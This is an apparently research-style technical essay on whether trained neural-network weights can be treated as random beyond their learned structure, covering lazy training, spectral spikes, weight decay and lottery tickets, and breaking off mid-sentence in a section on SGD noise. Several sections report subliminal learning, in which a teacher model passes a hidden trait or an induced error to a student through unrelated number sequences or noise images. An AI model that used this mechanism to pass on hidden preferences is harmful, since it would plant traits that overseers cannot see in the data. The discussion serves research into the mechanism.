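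Subliminal learning may be a practical example of training that stores what it learns in tiny coordinated changes to every weight. A "teacher" language model with some trait, such as an obsession with cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained only on those numbers can pick up the trait. Evidence conflicts on how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it depends on LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. The effect was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes and disappeared when all the weights were trainable. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer even between small language models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data or their size. The effect may be fragile, but it is a reason not to assume that training leaves a model's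 answers to a question unchanged just because the question looks unrelated to the training data.

### Lazy networks usually learn less

If lazy training worked as well as ordinary training, we might expect most networks to store what they learn in tiny coordinated changes to every weight. Chizat and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained two kinds of image network normally, then again with the outputs scaled up by ten million to force lazy training.

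| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

A method that uses fixed random features and learns no features of its own had reached 84.2 percent, far better than either lazy network.

Part of the gap comes from poor optimization, since the lazy networks did not even fit their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poorly conditioned equations, which make learning extremely slow in some directions. They mention another linearized network, with an architecture designed to avoid this problem, that reached 77.4 percent. Lazy training can therefore exceed 62 percent, although the better design still fell well short of ordinary networks.

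A second experiment is less open to this objection. Chizat and colleagues generated data in 100 dimensions from a small network with three hidden neurons, then trained wider networks to imitate it. With the 1/√n factor, which makes training lazy, the networks generalized poorly as they became wider. With the 1/n factor, the test error stayed close to zero. In two-dimensional versions of the task, ordinary training visibly moved neurons to match the original three, while lazy training fitted the examples without doing so.

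According to a reply under *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, kernels generally do worse than the original networks, but not by much, and researchers have mostly compared the two on problems that simpler methods already handled well. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes practical networks as often operating far from the lazy limit, with a kernel that changes during training to suit the task. We therefore shouldn't assume that a network trained from scratch has stored everything it learned in tiny changes.

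### Is fine-tuning lazy?

Fine-tuning is a better candidate because it starts from a network that already has useful features. Its starting weights are pretrained, not random, and the question is whether it stores what it adds in small coordinated changes to them.

Malladi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights, using 14 text-classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. They phrased each task as filling in a blank to resemble the model's original training. On 8 of the 14 tasks, fine-tuning consistently behaved like a kernel method, though the criteria were fairly loose. For example, the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning. On a film-review task with 16 examples per class, kernel regression scored 88.3 percent and ordinary fine-tuning 89.0. On a question-classification task whose prompt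 was just a colon, kernel regression scored 56.0 and fine-tuning 80.3. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a poor prompt forces the model to adapt more.

The distance that weights move is a poor guide to whether training was lazy, because a model can stay close to its pretrained weights without becoming much more linear. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base using LoRA and a penalty for moving away from the starting point. On a sentiment task, a moderately strong penalty cut the distance that the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy hardly changed, at 91.2 percent against 91.6. But the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of its linear approximation, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are identical, fell only from 0.54 to 0.43.

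The clearest evidence of laziness in larger models comes from reinforcement learning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared published language models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights with linear approximations around the models they started from. Four models trained by RLVR diverged from these approximations by 0.042 to 0.125, while two trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, diverged by 12.7 and 17.9. The tangent kernel also changed much less under reinforcement learning.

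The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is always lazy and supervised fine-tuning never is, because it doesn't control for how much each method changed the model, and smaller changes are easier to approximate linearly. Supervised fine-tuning on a few dozen examples was often close to lazy in RoBERTa, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the linear approximation began to break down when they prolonged reinforcement learning on hard problems.

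The learning rate probably explains some of the variation. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) shows in a simplified model that small learning rates keep fine-tuning close to the pretrained features, while large ones cause feature learning. Malladi and colleagues saw something similar. The kernel could solve a news-classification task, but fine-tuning on that task with Adam at the best-performing learning rate did not behave like a kernel method.

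Lazy fine-tuning also has theoretical support. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when sufficiently wide networks containing transformer decoders start from pretrained weights. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that the kernel of a real language model changed in size during fine-tuning but kept almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. This is weaker evidence of a stable kernel than it seems, because a few large entries can keep the similarity high while the rest of the kernel changes.

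Even when fine-tuning is nearly lazy, it may not change every weight. In the four reinforcement-learning models that Nguyen and colleagues examined, between 45.5 and 79.9 percent of the weights were unchanged. Zhu and colleagues argue that updates look sparser than they are because rounding at limited numerical precision hides very small changes. But the published models work with those weights unchanged, so whatever they learned must be in the weights that did change, which still number in the hundreds of millions or more.

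The changes may also be simpler than their number suggests. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) used singular value decomposition to split the weight changes from reinforcement learning into pieces ordered by size. Most of the improvement in reasoning came from the first piece, though it did not account for most of the total size of the change. The remaining singular values declined in a nearly straight line, which the paper interprets as evidence that training produced them systematically. That inference is doubtful, because the sorted singular values of a square matrix of independent random numbers also decline in a nearly straight line over most of their range. The useful part of a weight change could therefore be a single piece, with the rest close to noise. A single piece can still involve every weight in a matrix. In the 10,000-neuron example,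 one training step changed the incoming weights of every active neuron, but the matrix of changes had only one nonzero singular value.

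## When a network learns new features, are the other weights left random?

When a network learns new features, gradient descent can put most of what the network learns into a few strong directions of each weight matrix and leave the rest close to its random starting values. This suits the presumption of independence better than lazy training, which spreads the learning across tiny changes to every weight. If an explanation takes the strong directions as S, the residual R looks like a fresh random matrix. But gradient descent computes those directions from the same random weights that end up in R, so R can still depend on S.

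### A strong change made of tiny entries

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, worked out how large a weight change must be for a wide network to learn features. Feature learning here means that a training step changes the numbers in each hidden layer by an amount comparable to the numbers themselves, however wide the network is. Their condition is on a matrix's largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. If a matrix turns p numbers into q numbers, the largest singular values of the starting matrix and of the change should both be of order √(q/p), which is order 1 for a square matrix.

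Two matrices can match in this way and still differ greatly in total size (the Frobenius norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. A random n-by-n matrix has n singular values of order 1, so its total size is about √n. A change with only one large singular value has a total size of about 1. At a width of 4,096, the change is about 1/64, or 1.6 percent, of the size of the starting matrix.

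As in the 10,000-neuron example, a step on a single training example changes a weight matrix by a rank-one matrix, which has only one nonzero singular value. A step on a batch averages many of these rank-one matrices, so its rank could be much higher. Yang and colleagues measured the stable rank of such updates (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest) in networks 300 neurons wide, using CIFAR-10 photographs. It stayed below 10 even for large batches, while a Gaussian random matrix of the same width would have a stable rank of about 75.

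Comparing individual weights misses such a change. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/4,096 has singular values from about 0 to 2. Adding a single piece with a singular value of 2, as large as the largest in the original matrix, changes a typical weight of about 0.016 by about 0.0005, or 3 percent. (This is twice the 1.6 percent above because the piece has strength 2 instead of 1.) The root-mean-square weight grows by only 0.05 percent, and the histogram still looks bell-shaped.

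A singular value decomposition finds the change easily. The change in row i and column j is 2uᵢvⱼ, where u and v are lists of 4,096 numbers, and the squares in each list add up to 1. If we multiply every weight by uᵢvⱼ and add up the results, the change contributes 2, while the starting weights contribute a random number of about 0.016. This resembles the hidden sign pattern among a million weights, but here two short lists describe the whole pattern, instead of a separate sign for each of 16.8 million weights, so it is practical to search for. The decomposition finds the u and v that give the largest sum, which is the largest singular value. It is about 2 for the starting matrix and 2.5 with the change added, and the difference is more than a hundred times the usual variation in this value.

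Yang and colleagues also trained networks between 16 and 4,096 neurons wide to tell airplanes from automobiles. With a scaling that satisfies their condition, the relative change in the largest singular value stayed roughly constant as the networks widened, even though the relative change in total size shrank. With the scaling that produces lazy training, both relative changes shrank. The largest singular value can therefore change noticeably in wide networks even when, as is commonly claimed, the individual weights barely move.

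### One gradient step adds one spike

We can follow the first step of this process exactly in a network with one hidden layer. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) let the number of neurons *N*, the number of inputs *d* and the number of training examples grow in proportion. They keep the outgoing weights *a* at their random values and take one gradient step on the matrix *W* of incoming weights.

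The gradient for each neuron contains the slope of the nonlinear function at that neuron. This slope has an average value, which is the same for all neurons, plus a remainder that varies. The average part changes W by a multiple of

β aᵀ

where β is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. Every neuron's incoming weights therefore move along the same direction β, by an amount proportional to that neuron's outgoing weight. The remainder is spread over many directions and has no large singular value, so the step is nearly rank one.

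Whether the step shows in the singular values depends on its strength θ, which is proportional to the learning rate. If W is square, the largest singular value stays at 2 as long as θ is at most 1. Above that, a spike separates from the others, at

θ + 1/θ

which is 2.5 for θ = 2, as in the earlier example. For other shapes the threshold is (N/d)^(1/4). In the limit, the other singular values don't change, and their squares still follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, the distribution expected of a large matrix with independent random entries. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) extends the split into a spike and a random-looking bulk to clustered data.

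A step below the threshold still matters, but anyone relying on the spectrum could miss it. At θ = 0.9 and a width of 4,096, the sum along the right pattern moves by about 58 standard deviations, while the largest singular value doesn't move. Someone who explained only the visible spikes would leave this change in the residual, where it would look like noise.

Ba and colleagues also proved a result that favours treating the unexplained part as noise. With a learning rate that stays fixed as the network grows, they could replace the nonlinear part of the hidden features with independent Gaussian noise without changing the prediction error. This holds after any fixed number of steps, if the outgoing weights are then refitted on new data. The noise replaces part of the neurons' outputs, not part of the weights, but the substitution is of the same kind. However, when this equivalence holds, the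 network can't beat the best linear model of its inputs. To learn a nonlinear target, the network has to break the equivalence, for example by taking a step that grows like √N. In simulations, longer training could also break it.

### More steps add more spikes

A larger first gradient step can add more than one feature to the weights. In *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) showed that when the learning rate grows with the amount of data, the hidden features gain several spikes, each corresponding to a polynomial of a learned direction.

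Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, added a second step. If the two learning rates grow like N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2, the second step can add at most α₂/(1/2 − α₁) new directions, rounded down. For exponents of 0.3 and 0.4, the limit is two new directions, although one of them vanishes for the symmetric nonlinear function in their simulation. With 20,000 neurons, they saw one spike after the first step and two after the second, which matches the theory.

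They also point out that when the first exponent reaches 1/2, the remainder of the gradient becomes as strong as the starting matrix. The remainder still acts essentially like independent noise and only increases the variance of the untrained weights, so in this case a residual that includes part of the training change is random-like.

Their comparison of fresh and reused data supports the premise less. They used a cubic target with no linear part, which the first gradient step can't learn. If the second step uses new examples, none of the directions it adds overlap with the target, but if it reuses the same examples, one of them does, because the weights already depend on those examples' labels. A calculation that assumes the weights are independent of the data would predict no overlap in either case, which is wrong when the examples are reused.

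Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) study longer training in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*. They write a trained matrix as its starting value plus one rank-one piece for each example at each step. Their equations, derived with non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, predict when each spike leaves the bulk and how it then grows, while the bulk keeps its Marchenko–Pastur shape throughout. They found the same pattern in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 for thousands of steps, and networks with 256 channels behaved much like networks with 2,048.

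### The spikes depend on the random weights

Keeping the spikes as S and replacing everything else with fresh random numbers can fail, even though the results so far suggest this approach. The learned changes fit the particular random weights they were computed from, which is also why redrawing the starting weights failed after lazy training.

In the one-step example, the change to the incoming weights is S = θβaᵀ, if we scale β and a to length 1. The outgoing weights a are untrained and still exactly Gaussian. Ignoring constant factors and the nonlinearity, S changes the output for an input x by

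(β·x) × θ × (a·a)

Since a·a = 1, the change is θ(β·x). If we replace the outgoing weights with a fresh random list a′ and keep S, the last factor becomes a′·a, which for 10,000 neurons is typically about 0.01 in size, with a random sign. Almost all of the learned effect disappears, even though we kept the whole spike.

In deeper networks, the same thing happens with whole matrices. Let R be the random starting matrix of one layer, and let g be the error signal at its output, scaled to length 1. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, sends g back through the transpose of R, so the layer below receives Rᵀg. For an input x of length 1, that layer's weights change by a multiple of

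S = (Rᵀg)xᵀ

On the next forward pass, x goes through S and then through R, which gives RSx = RRᵀg. The component of this vector along g is gᵀRRᵀg, the squared length of Rᵀg. It is a sum of squares, so nothing cancels, and it is close to 1, whereas the presumption of independence gives zero. If we instead draw a fresh matrix R′ for the upper layer, the result is R′Rᵀg, whose component along g is typically only 1/√n, or 0.016 at a width of 4,096.

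After another step, the dependence between the two layers also appears within a single matrix. The upper layer's next update is an error signal multiplied by the layer's inputs, which have just moved along Rᵀg. The spike in the upper matrix therefore contains information from that matrix's own starting weights, so splitting the matrix into S and R doesn't make the two parts independent.

*Tensor Programs III* (2020) notes that earlier theorems about wide networks covered expressions like AᵀAv, where a random matrix and its transpose act in turn, only under further restrictions. It proves a more general theorem without those restrictions. Standard formulas for a spike in a random matrix usually assume that the spike and the noise are independent. Lauditi and colleagues track the dependence between them with response functions, which measure how much a spike would change if the random starting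 weights changed slightly.

### When the dependence can be ignored

Theorists of wide networks often use the gradient independence assumption, which treats the backward-pass weights as an independent copy of the forward-pass weights. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, this assumption gives correct results for standard networks before training. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, found that it can fail once a network learns features.

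In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) measured the error the shortcut causes in residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Before training, the mean squared error in each number in the backward pass is at most of order 1/n, where n is the width. After a single training step, the shortcut gives a different answer even at infinite width, because of terms like RRᵀg.

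Depth can make the difference negligible. If each of L layers adds a correction scaled by 1/√L, the missing term is of order 1/L² per layer, or 1/L in total, while the main effect of training is of order 1 in total. Yao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks of width 128. They gave the backward pass an independent copy of the initial random weights and applied the same updates to both copies. The losses closely followed those of ordinary training even at moderate depth in networks with the 1/√L scaling, but not in networks without it.

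This is good evidence that some of the dependence between layers is harmless in deep residual networks. But the experiment replaced the weights during training, so the network could adapt, and both passes used the same output weights. The experiment doesn't show that replacing the output weights after training would work, and doing so failed in the one-step example.

When redrawing random weights, it is safer to redraw whole neurons than to redraw their incoming and outgoing weights separately. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Artificial Neural Networks*, treat the neurons of a network with one hidden layer as interacting particles that start independently. As the width n grows, the network's output approaches an average over a smooth distribution of neurons, with fluctuations of order 1/√n. Each neuron has an outgoing weight c and a list of incoming weights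 z, and the network's output on input x is the average of c × φ(x, z) over neurons. If c averages zero and were independent of z, the output would be zero for every x, so everything the network computes comes from the correlation between c and z. Redrawing whole neurons preserves this correlation because each c stays with its own z, whereas drawing c and z separately removes it.

### Which results need infinite width or few steps

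Most of the theorems and calculations describe a limit in which the width grows while the number of training steps stays fixed.

| Result | Width | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Strong change with small total size (Yang and colleagues) | Gives growth rates with width, not exact sizes | Batch size stays fixed as width grows |
| One spike and an unchanged bulk (Ba and colleagues) | Infinite, in proportion to inputs and data | One step on the first layer |
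| Several spikes (Moniri and Hassani) | Infinite, in proportion to inputs and data | Two steps on the first layer |
| Spikes that grow over many steps (Lauditi and colleagues) | Infinite; if width is in proportion to data, linear networks only | Number of steps stays fixed as width grows |
| Harmless copy of the backward weights (Yao and colleagues) | Infinite, followed by infinite depth | Number of steps stays fixed |

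The fresh draw fails even without either condition. After one step at a width of 4,096, its answer is already about 64 times too small. The gap grows with width because the correct answer stays near 1, while the fresh draw gives 1/√n at width n.

The number of outputs also matters. The spike theories assume that it stays small compared with the width, but a language model has one output for each token in its vocabulary. Lauditi and colleagues trained models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens and widths such as 768, and found that training reshaped the whole bulk instead of adding a few spikes. They reproduced a similar effect in a linear network whose number of outputs grows in proportion to its width, where a single gradient step moves the bulk away from the Marchenko–Pastur law. In such models, removing a few strong directions may leave a residual that doesn't look random even on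 its own.

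## How much of the random starting point survives training?

In long training runs, weight decay can remove almost all of the starting weights, and where they survive, other random numbers often can't replace them. This makes the presumption of independence harder to justify than it would be if the residual were just the untouched starting weights.

### How weight decay shrinks the starting weights

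Many language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate operation. At each step it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. It then subtracts η times an update u, which it computes from the gradients. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, write out the result of repeating this T times. With a constant learning rate, it is

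θ_T = (1 − ηλ)^T θ₀ − η Σ (1 − ηλ)^(T−t) uₜ

The first term is what directly remains of the starting weights θ₀. Since ηλ is tiny, the factor (1 − ηλ)^T is almost exactly exp(−ηλT). For η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and T = 100,000, the exponent is −3, which leaves about 5 percent of each starting weight.

Most developers lower the learning rate during training, which also weakens the decay because η appears in the decay factor. The exponent is then −λ times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If the rate falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over the same 100,000 steps, the sum is half as large and about 22 percent remains.

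Even if only 5 percent of each starting weight survives training, someone who saved the starting weights can easily detect it. If the trained weights are about as large overall as the starting ones, the correlation between the two is about 0.05. For a million weights, the sum of each trained weight times its starting value would then be about 50 standard deviations from zero. But the surviving part makes up only 0.25 percent of the total squared size of the trained weights, so most of the residual must have come from somewhere else.

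### Published settings of open-weight models

Some developers publish enough detail for us to apply the formula. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives the full schedule for a model with 552 billion weights. *GLM-4.5* (2025) gives the learning rates and batch sizes for another large model, which is enough to calculate an upper limit. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) lists settings for OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, and uses the same schedule for runs that stop a tenth of the way through. All three set λ to 0.1.

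| Training run | Steps | Learning rate | Starting weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B schedule, stopped at 200 billion tokens | 48,000 | Close to 0.0004 throughout | 15% |
| OLMo-1B schedule, full 2 trillion tokens | 477,000 | Falls from 0.0004 to 0.00004 | 0.003% |
| GLM-4.5, first 15 trillion tokens | At least 234,000 | Falls from 0.00025 towards 0.000025 | At most about 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 trillion tokens | 447,000 | 0.00026 for 28 trillion tokens, then falls to 0.000026 | 0.012% |

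How much of the starting weights survives depends mostly on the length of training. A short research run can keep a substantial part of them, while a full run with the same settings keeps almost none. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the remaining 0.012 percent would be undetectable in a single 5,120-by-2,304 matrix, because comparing the matrix with its saved starting weights would give a signal of less than half a standard deviation.

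These figures apply only to weights that the developers chose to decay. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a 23-billion-weight model with no decay on the embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers), the normalization weights or the output layer. If a token never appears in the training text, its row in an undecayed embedding table gets no gradient either, so it keeps its random starting values exactly. Such rows are probably the purest leftover randomness in a modern language model, although each affects the output only when its token appears in the input.

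### What takes their place

As the starting weights shrink, a weighted sum of past updates replaces them. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) points out that this sum is an exponential moving average, in which older updates count for less. The average has a time scale of roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 33,000 in our example. By the end of training, an update made 33,000 steps earlier has shrunk to 37 percent of its original size, and one made 100,000 steps earlier has shrunk to 5 percent.

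When the learning rate falls, late updates are smaller when they enter the sum, but they also shrink less afterwards. As *Straight to Zero* (2025) notes, we therefore can't judge from the learning rate at a single moment how much an update contributes.

Bordt and colleagues calculated these weightings for real training runs. In a model with 124 million weights, part of the starting values remained at the end of training. In OLMo-7B, the updates from the first 40 percent of training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. In Llama 3 405B, the same was true of the updates from the first 10 percent, assuming a decay setting of 0.1.

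They also tested whether a model's behaviour changes as the formula suggests. They inserted benchmark questions into the training data of the 124-million-weight model, some of them 144 times, and then continued training on new text. At first the model did much better on the inserted questions than on comparable ones, but the advantage disappeared with enough further training. They repeated the later training with four different decay settings. Stronger decay made the advantage fade faster, and in every case it faded faster than the old updates shrank.

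In a long run with weight decay, the unexplained part of the weights consists mainly of accumulated updates, all of which the optimizer computed from data. These updates may still be random-like, but the reason would be that much of each one comes from the random choice of a batch, rather than that they were drawn at random like the starting weights.

### Indirect effects of the starting point

The starting weights can still influence a network after they have decayed, because they helped determine the early updates, which affected the later ones. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that language models have output biases before any training, and that these biases depend on the random seed. After training on about 10 billion tokens, each model's biases still correlated with those it started with, and models from other seeds had different biases. This was a short training run, though,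 so by the decay formula a good part of the starting weights may still have been present.

Longer training seems to weaken the influence of the starting weights. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. Classifiers could be trained to tell which model had written a piece of text, but the models became more alike as training continued to a trillion tokens.

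Other things besides weight decay can remove the influence of the starting point. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied the random starting weights of small image networks by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained them on CIFAR-10. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, all the networks fitted the training data, but their average test accuracy ranged from 85.0 percent down to 58.6 percent, depending on the starting scale. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference.

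With Adam and no weight decay, the gap between the best and worst starting scales was only 4.3 percentage points. SGD with a higher learning rate and strong weight decay reduced it to 0.3 percentage points. But these experiments measure only the effect of the starting weights' overall size, and a network could stop depending on that size while still depending on the particular random numbers.

### Resetting layers and redrawing them

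A more direct test is to put some of the starting weights back after training. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, did this one layer at a time, without changing the other layers or retraining the network. They either reset the layer to its saved starting values or replaced its weights with a fresh random draw from the same distribution.

In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, resetting any layer except the first to its own starting values caused little loss of accuracy. Replacing any layer's weights with newly drawn random values reduced the network to guessing. Both replacements are equally random and have indistinguishable histograms, but the trained first layer worked only with the particular random values that the layers above it had started with.

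This resembles the one-step example, in which redrawing the outgoing weights removed almost everything the network had learned, but here the network is fully trained. If an explanation covered only the first layer, the later layers would be in the residual. Their starting values would work nearly as well as their trained ones, but an estimate that averaged over all possible random values for those layers would still be badly wrong.

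Zhang and colleagues measured in two ways how far each layer moved from its starting weights during training. Neither measure was clearly related to the damage done by resetting the layer.

Residual networks, whose layers come in blocks, gave a different result. A block that tolerated a reset to its initial weights generally tolerated new random weights too, perhaps because the block's correction was much smaller than the input it was added to. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that some of the dependence between layers becomes harmless in deep residual networks.

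Zhang and colleagues also trained residual networks with many of the blocks frozen at their random starting values, and compared them with networks that lacked those blocks. The table gives test error rates in percent. ImageNet is a much larger and harder set of photographs than CIFAR-10.

| Network and data | Fully trained | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen from the start | Blocks removed |
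|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

On ImageNet, the 152-layer network with frozen random blocks performed much better than the one without them, so the trained layers used random features. In the 50-layer network, the frozen blocks worsened performance. Frozen weights fit the premise ideally in one respect, because they are exactly the original independent draws. But the layers trained around them depend on those draws, and an estimate has to account for that dependence.

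Blocks that tolerate being reset one at a time may not tolerate being reset together. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the tolerant layers of a 152-layer network at once, the network performed badly, but with another grouping they could reset about half the layers together with much less damage.

### Lottery tickets

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found a similar dependence on particular starting values when they proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2018. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained the smaller network again. The smaller network often matched the full network's accuracy. When they gave the same connections new random starting values instead, it usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

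According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large random network contains a few small networks, the "winning tickets", whose starting values happen to suit training. In later experiments on larger networks, resetting the weights to their values from shortly after the start of training worked better than resetting them to their starting values. A ticket can therefore depend on what the network learned in its first steps as well as on its random starting values.

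### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the clearest evidence that learned information can be tied to a particular starting point. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026.

Besides the experiments in which language models pass on a trait through number sequences, they devised a version with small image networks, which is easier to analyse. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated it as follows:

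1. They gave a network ten outputs for the ten digits and some extra outputs that had no assigned meaning.
2. They trained a "teacher" copy to recognize MNIST digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The extra outputs changed as well, because they shared a hidden layer with the digit outputs.
3. They took a "student" copy with the teacher's original random starting weights, and trained it to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of pure noise.

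The student never received a digit, a label or any of the teacher's digit outputs, but it recognized 75.16 percent of the test digits. A student with different random starting weights scored 9.52 percent, no better than guessing. Accuracy was also at chance when Li and colleagues froze the student's shared hidden layer and trained only the extra outputs. It was 73.11 percent when they froze both sets of outputs and trained only the hidden layer, so the student learned to recognize digits through changes to the shared layer.

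### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the student's first step, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after training. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the extra outputs with respect to the weights, with a row for each extra output on each noise image. If Δ is small, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

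δ = ηJᵀJΔ

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, we multiply δ by Δ, weight by weight, and add up the products:

Δ·δ = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the extra outputs don't respond to what the teacher learned.

We can also see why the student gets better at recognizing digits. Suppose that the teacher took one gradient step too, so that Δ = −η′g, where g is the gradient of the digit loss at θ₀ and η′ is the teacher's learning rate. To a first approximation, the student's step then changes the digit loss by

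g·δ = −(η/η′)‖JΔ‖²

This can't be positive, so a small enough step will not make the student worse at recognizing digits and will usually make it better. The result holds for any training images on which the extra outputs respond to Δ.

The derivation fails if the student and teacher start from different random weights. The student has its own matrix of derivatives, J′, and the difference between its outputs and the teacher's comes partly from their different starting weights. The product with Δ is no longer a sum of squares, so its terms can have either sign, and they mostly cancel.

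The teacher's outputs on noise contain information about digits, but a student trained on them by gradient descent can therefore learn it only if it has the same starting weights as the teacher. If we treated the student's starting weights as drawn independently of the teacher's, we would predict almost no transfer. That prediction is correct when the starting weights differ but wrong when they are shared.

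### Beyond the first step

The theorem covers only one step near the shared start. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) compared the student's training gradient at every step of longer runs with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was positive on 78 percent of steps. Over 100 runs, the students reached an average accuracy of 55.28 percent.

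This network has about 270,000 weights, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.002, positive or negative. The measured value is only about four times as large, which is easy to miss in a single step, but it was mostly positive, so its effects accumulated over roughly 300 steps.

Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each update that pointed in the digit-improving direction. Accuracy fell to 10.14 percent, while the student learned to match the extra outputs just as well as before. The student therefore needed this part to learn about digits, although it made up very little of each update.

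A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher doesn't always pick up the teacher's errors. Zhang and Chen trained a network to recognize both digits and clothing, then altered it to make a teacher that confused trousers with sandals. The student started from the original network and learned only from the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. A very narrow fully connected student picked up about 41 percent of the teacher's confusion, and two small convolutional networks picked up almost none. In those networks, the digit outputs hardly responded to the weight changes that caused the confusion, so JΔ contained little information about it.

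### Subliminal learning in language models

In language models, the shared starting point is usually a pretrained model instead of a random draw. Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a hidden preference for cats and had it write number sequences. They then trained a second copy of the model on those sequences, and it named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1 percent of answers. A copy trained on sequences from a model without the preference did so in 2.9 percent.

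*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains such results by comparing the teacher to a random network. A preference for cats arbitrarily shifts the probabilities of certain numbers, and only a model with nearly the same weights links that shift to cats. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect.

The one-step theorem probably doesn't explain everything in language models. It describes plain gradient descent on all the weights, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that neither training all the weights nor using plain SGD passed on the preference in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Plain SGD failed even when the student matched the training data about as well as with Adam. The theorem rules out a harmful first-order effect but doesn't determine the size of the helpful one, which may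 be too small to notice in these models.

The effect also depends on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers with the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) used in training. Without that prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 percent, not far above the original model's 8.9 percent.

More information about the teacher's outputs can make transfer easier. *Beyond Owls* (2026) taught a teacher to predict sets of four numbers, then trained students on its continuations of unrelated lists of words. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token had an average error of 3.73, compared with 1.05 for the teacher. A student that learned only from the words the teacher chose had an average error of 5.88, which is worse than always guessing the mean.

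## Is the noise of stochastic gradient descent shaped by the task?

The noise of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) depends heavily on the task, because random batches of data push the weights hardest in the directions that affect the loss most. But the loss also pulls the weights back hardest in those directions. In the simplest theory the two effects cancel, so the weights fluctuate equally in all directions, as they would under independent noise. Real training departs from this theory in several ways, but only some of them would noticeably change a network's outputs.

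### What gradient noise is

Computing the gradient on all the training data at every step would take too long, so SGD uses a random batch of B examples instead. The gradient noise ξ is the difference between the two:

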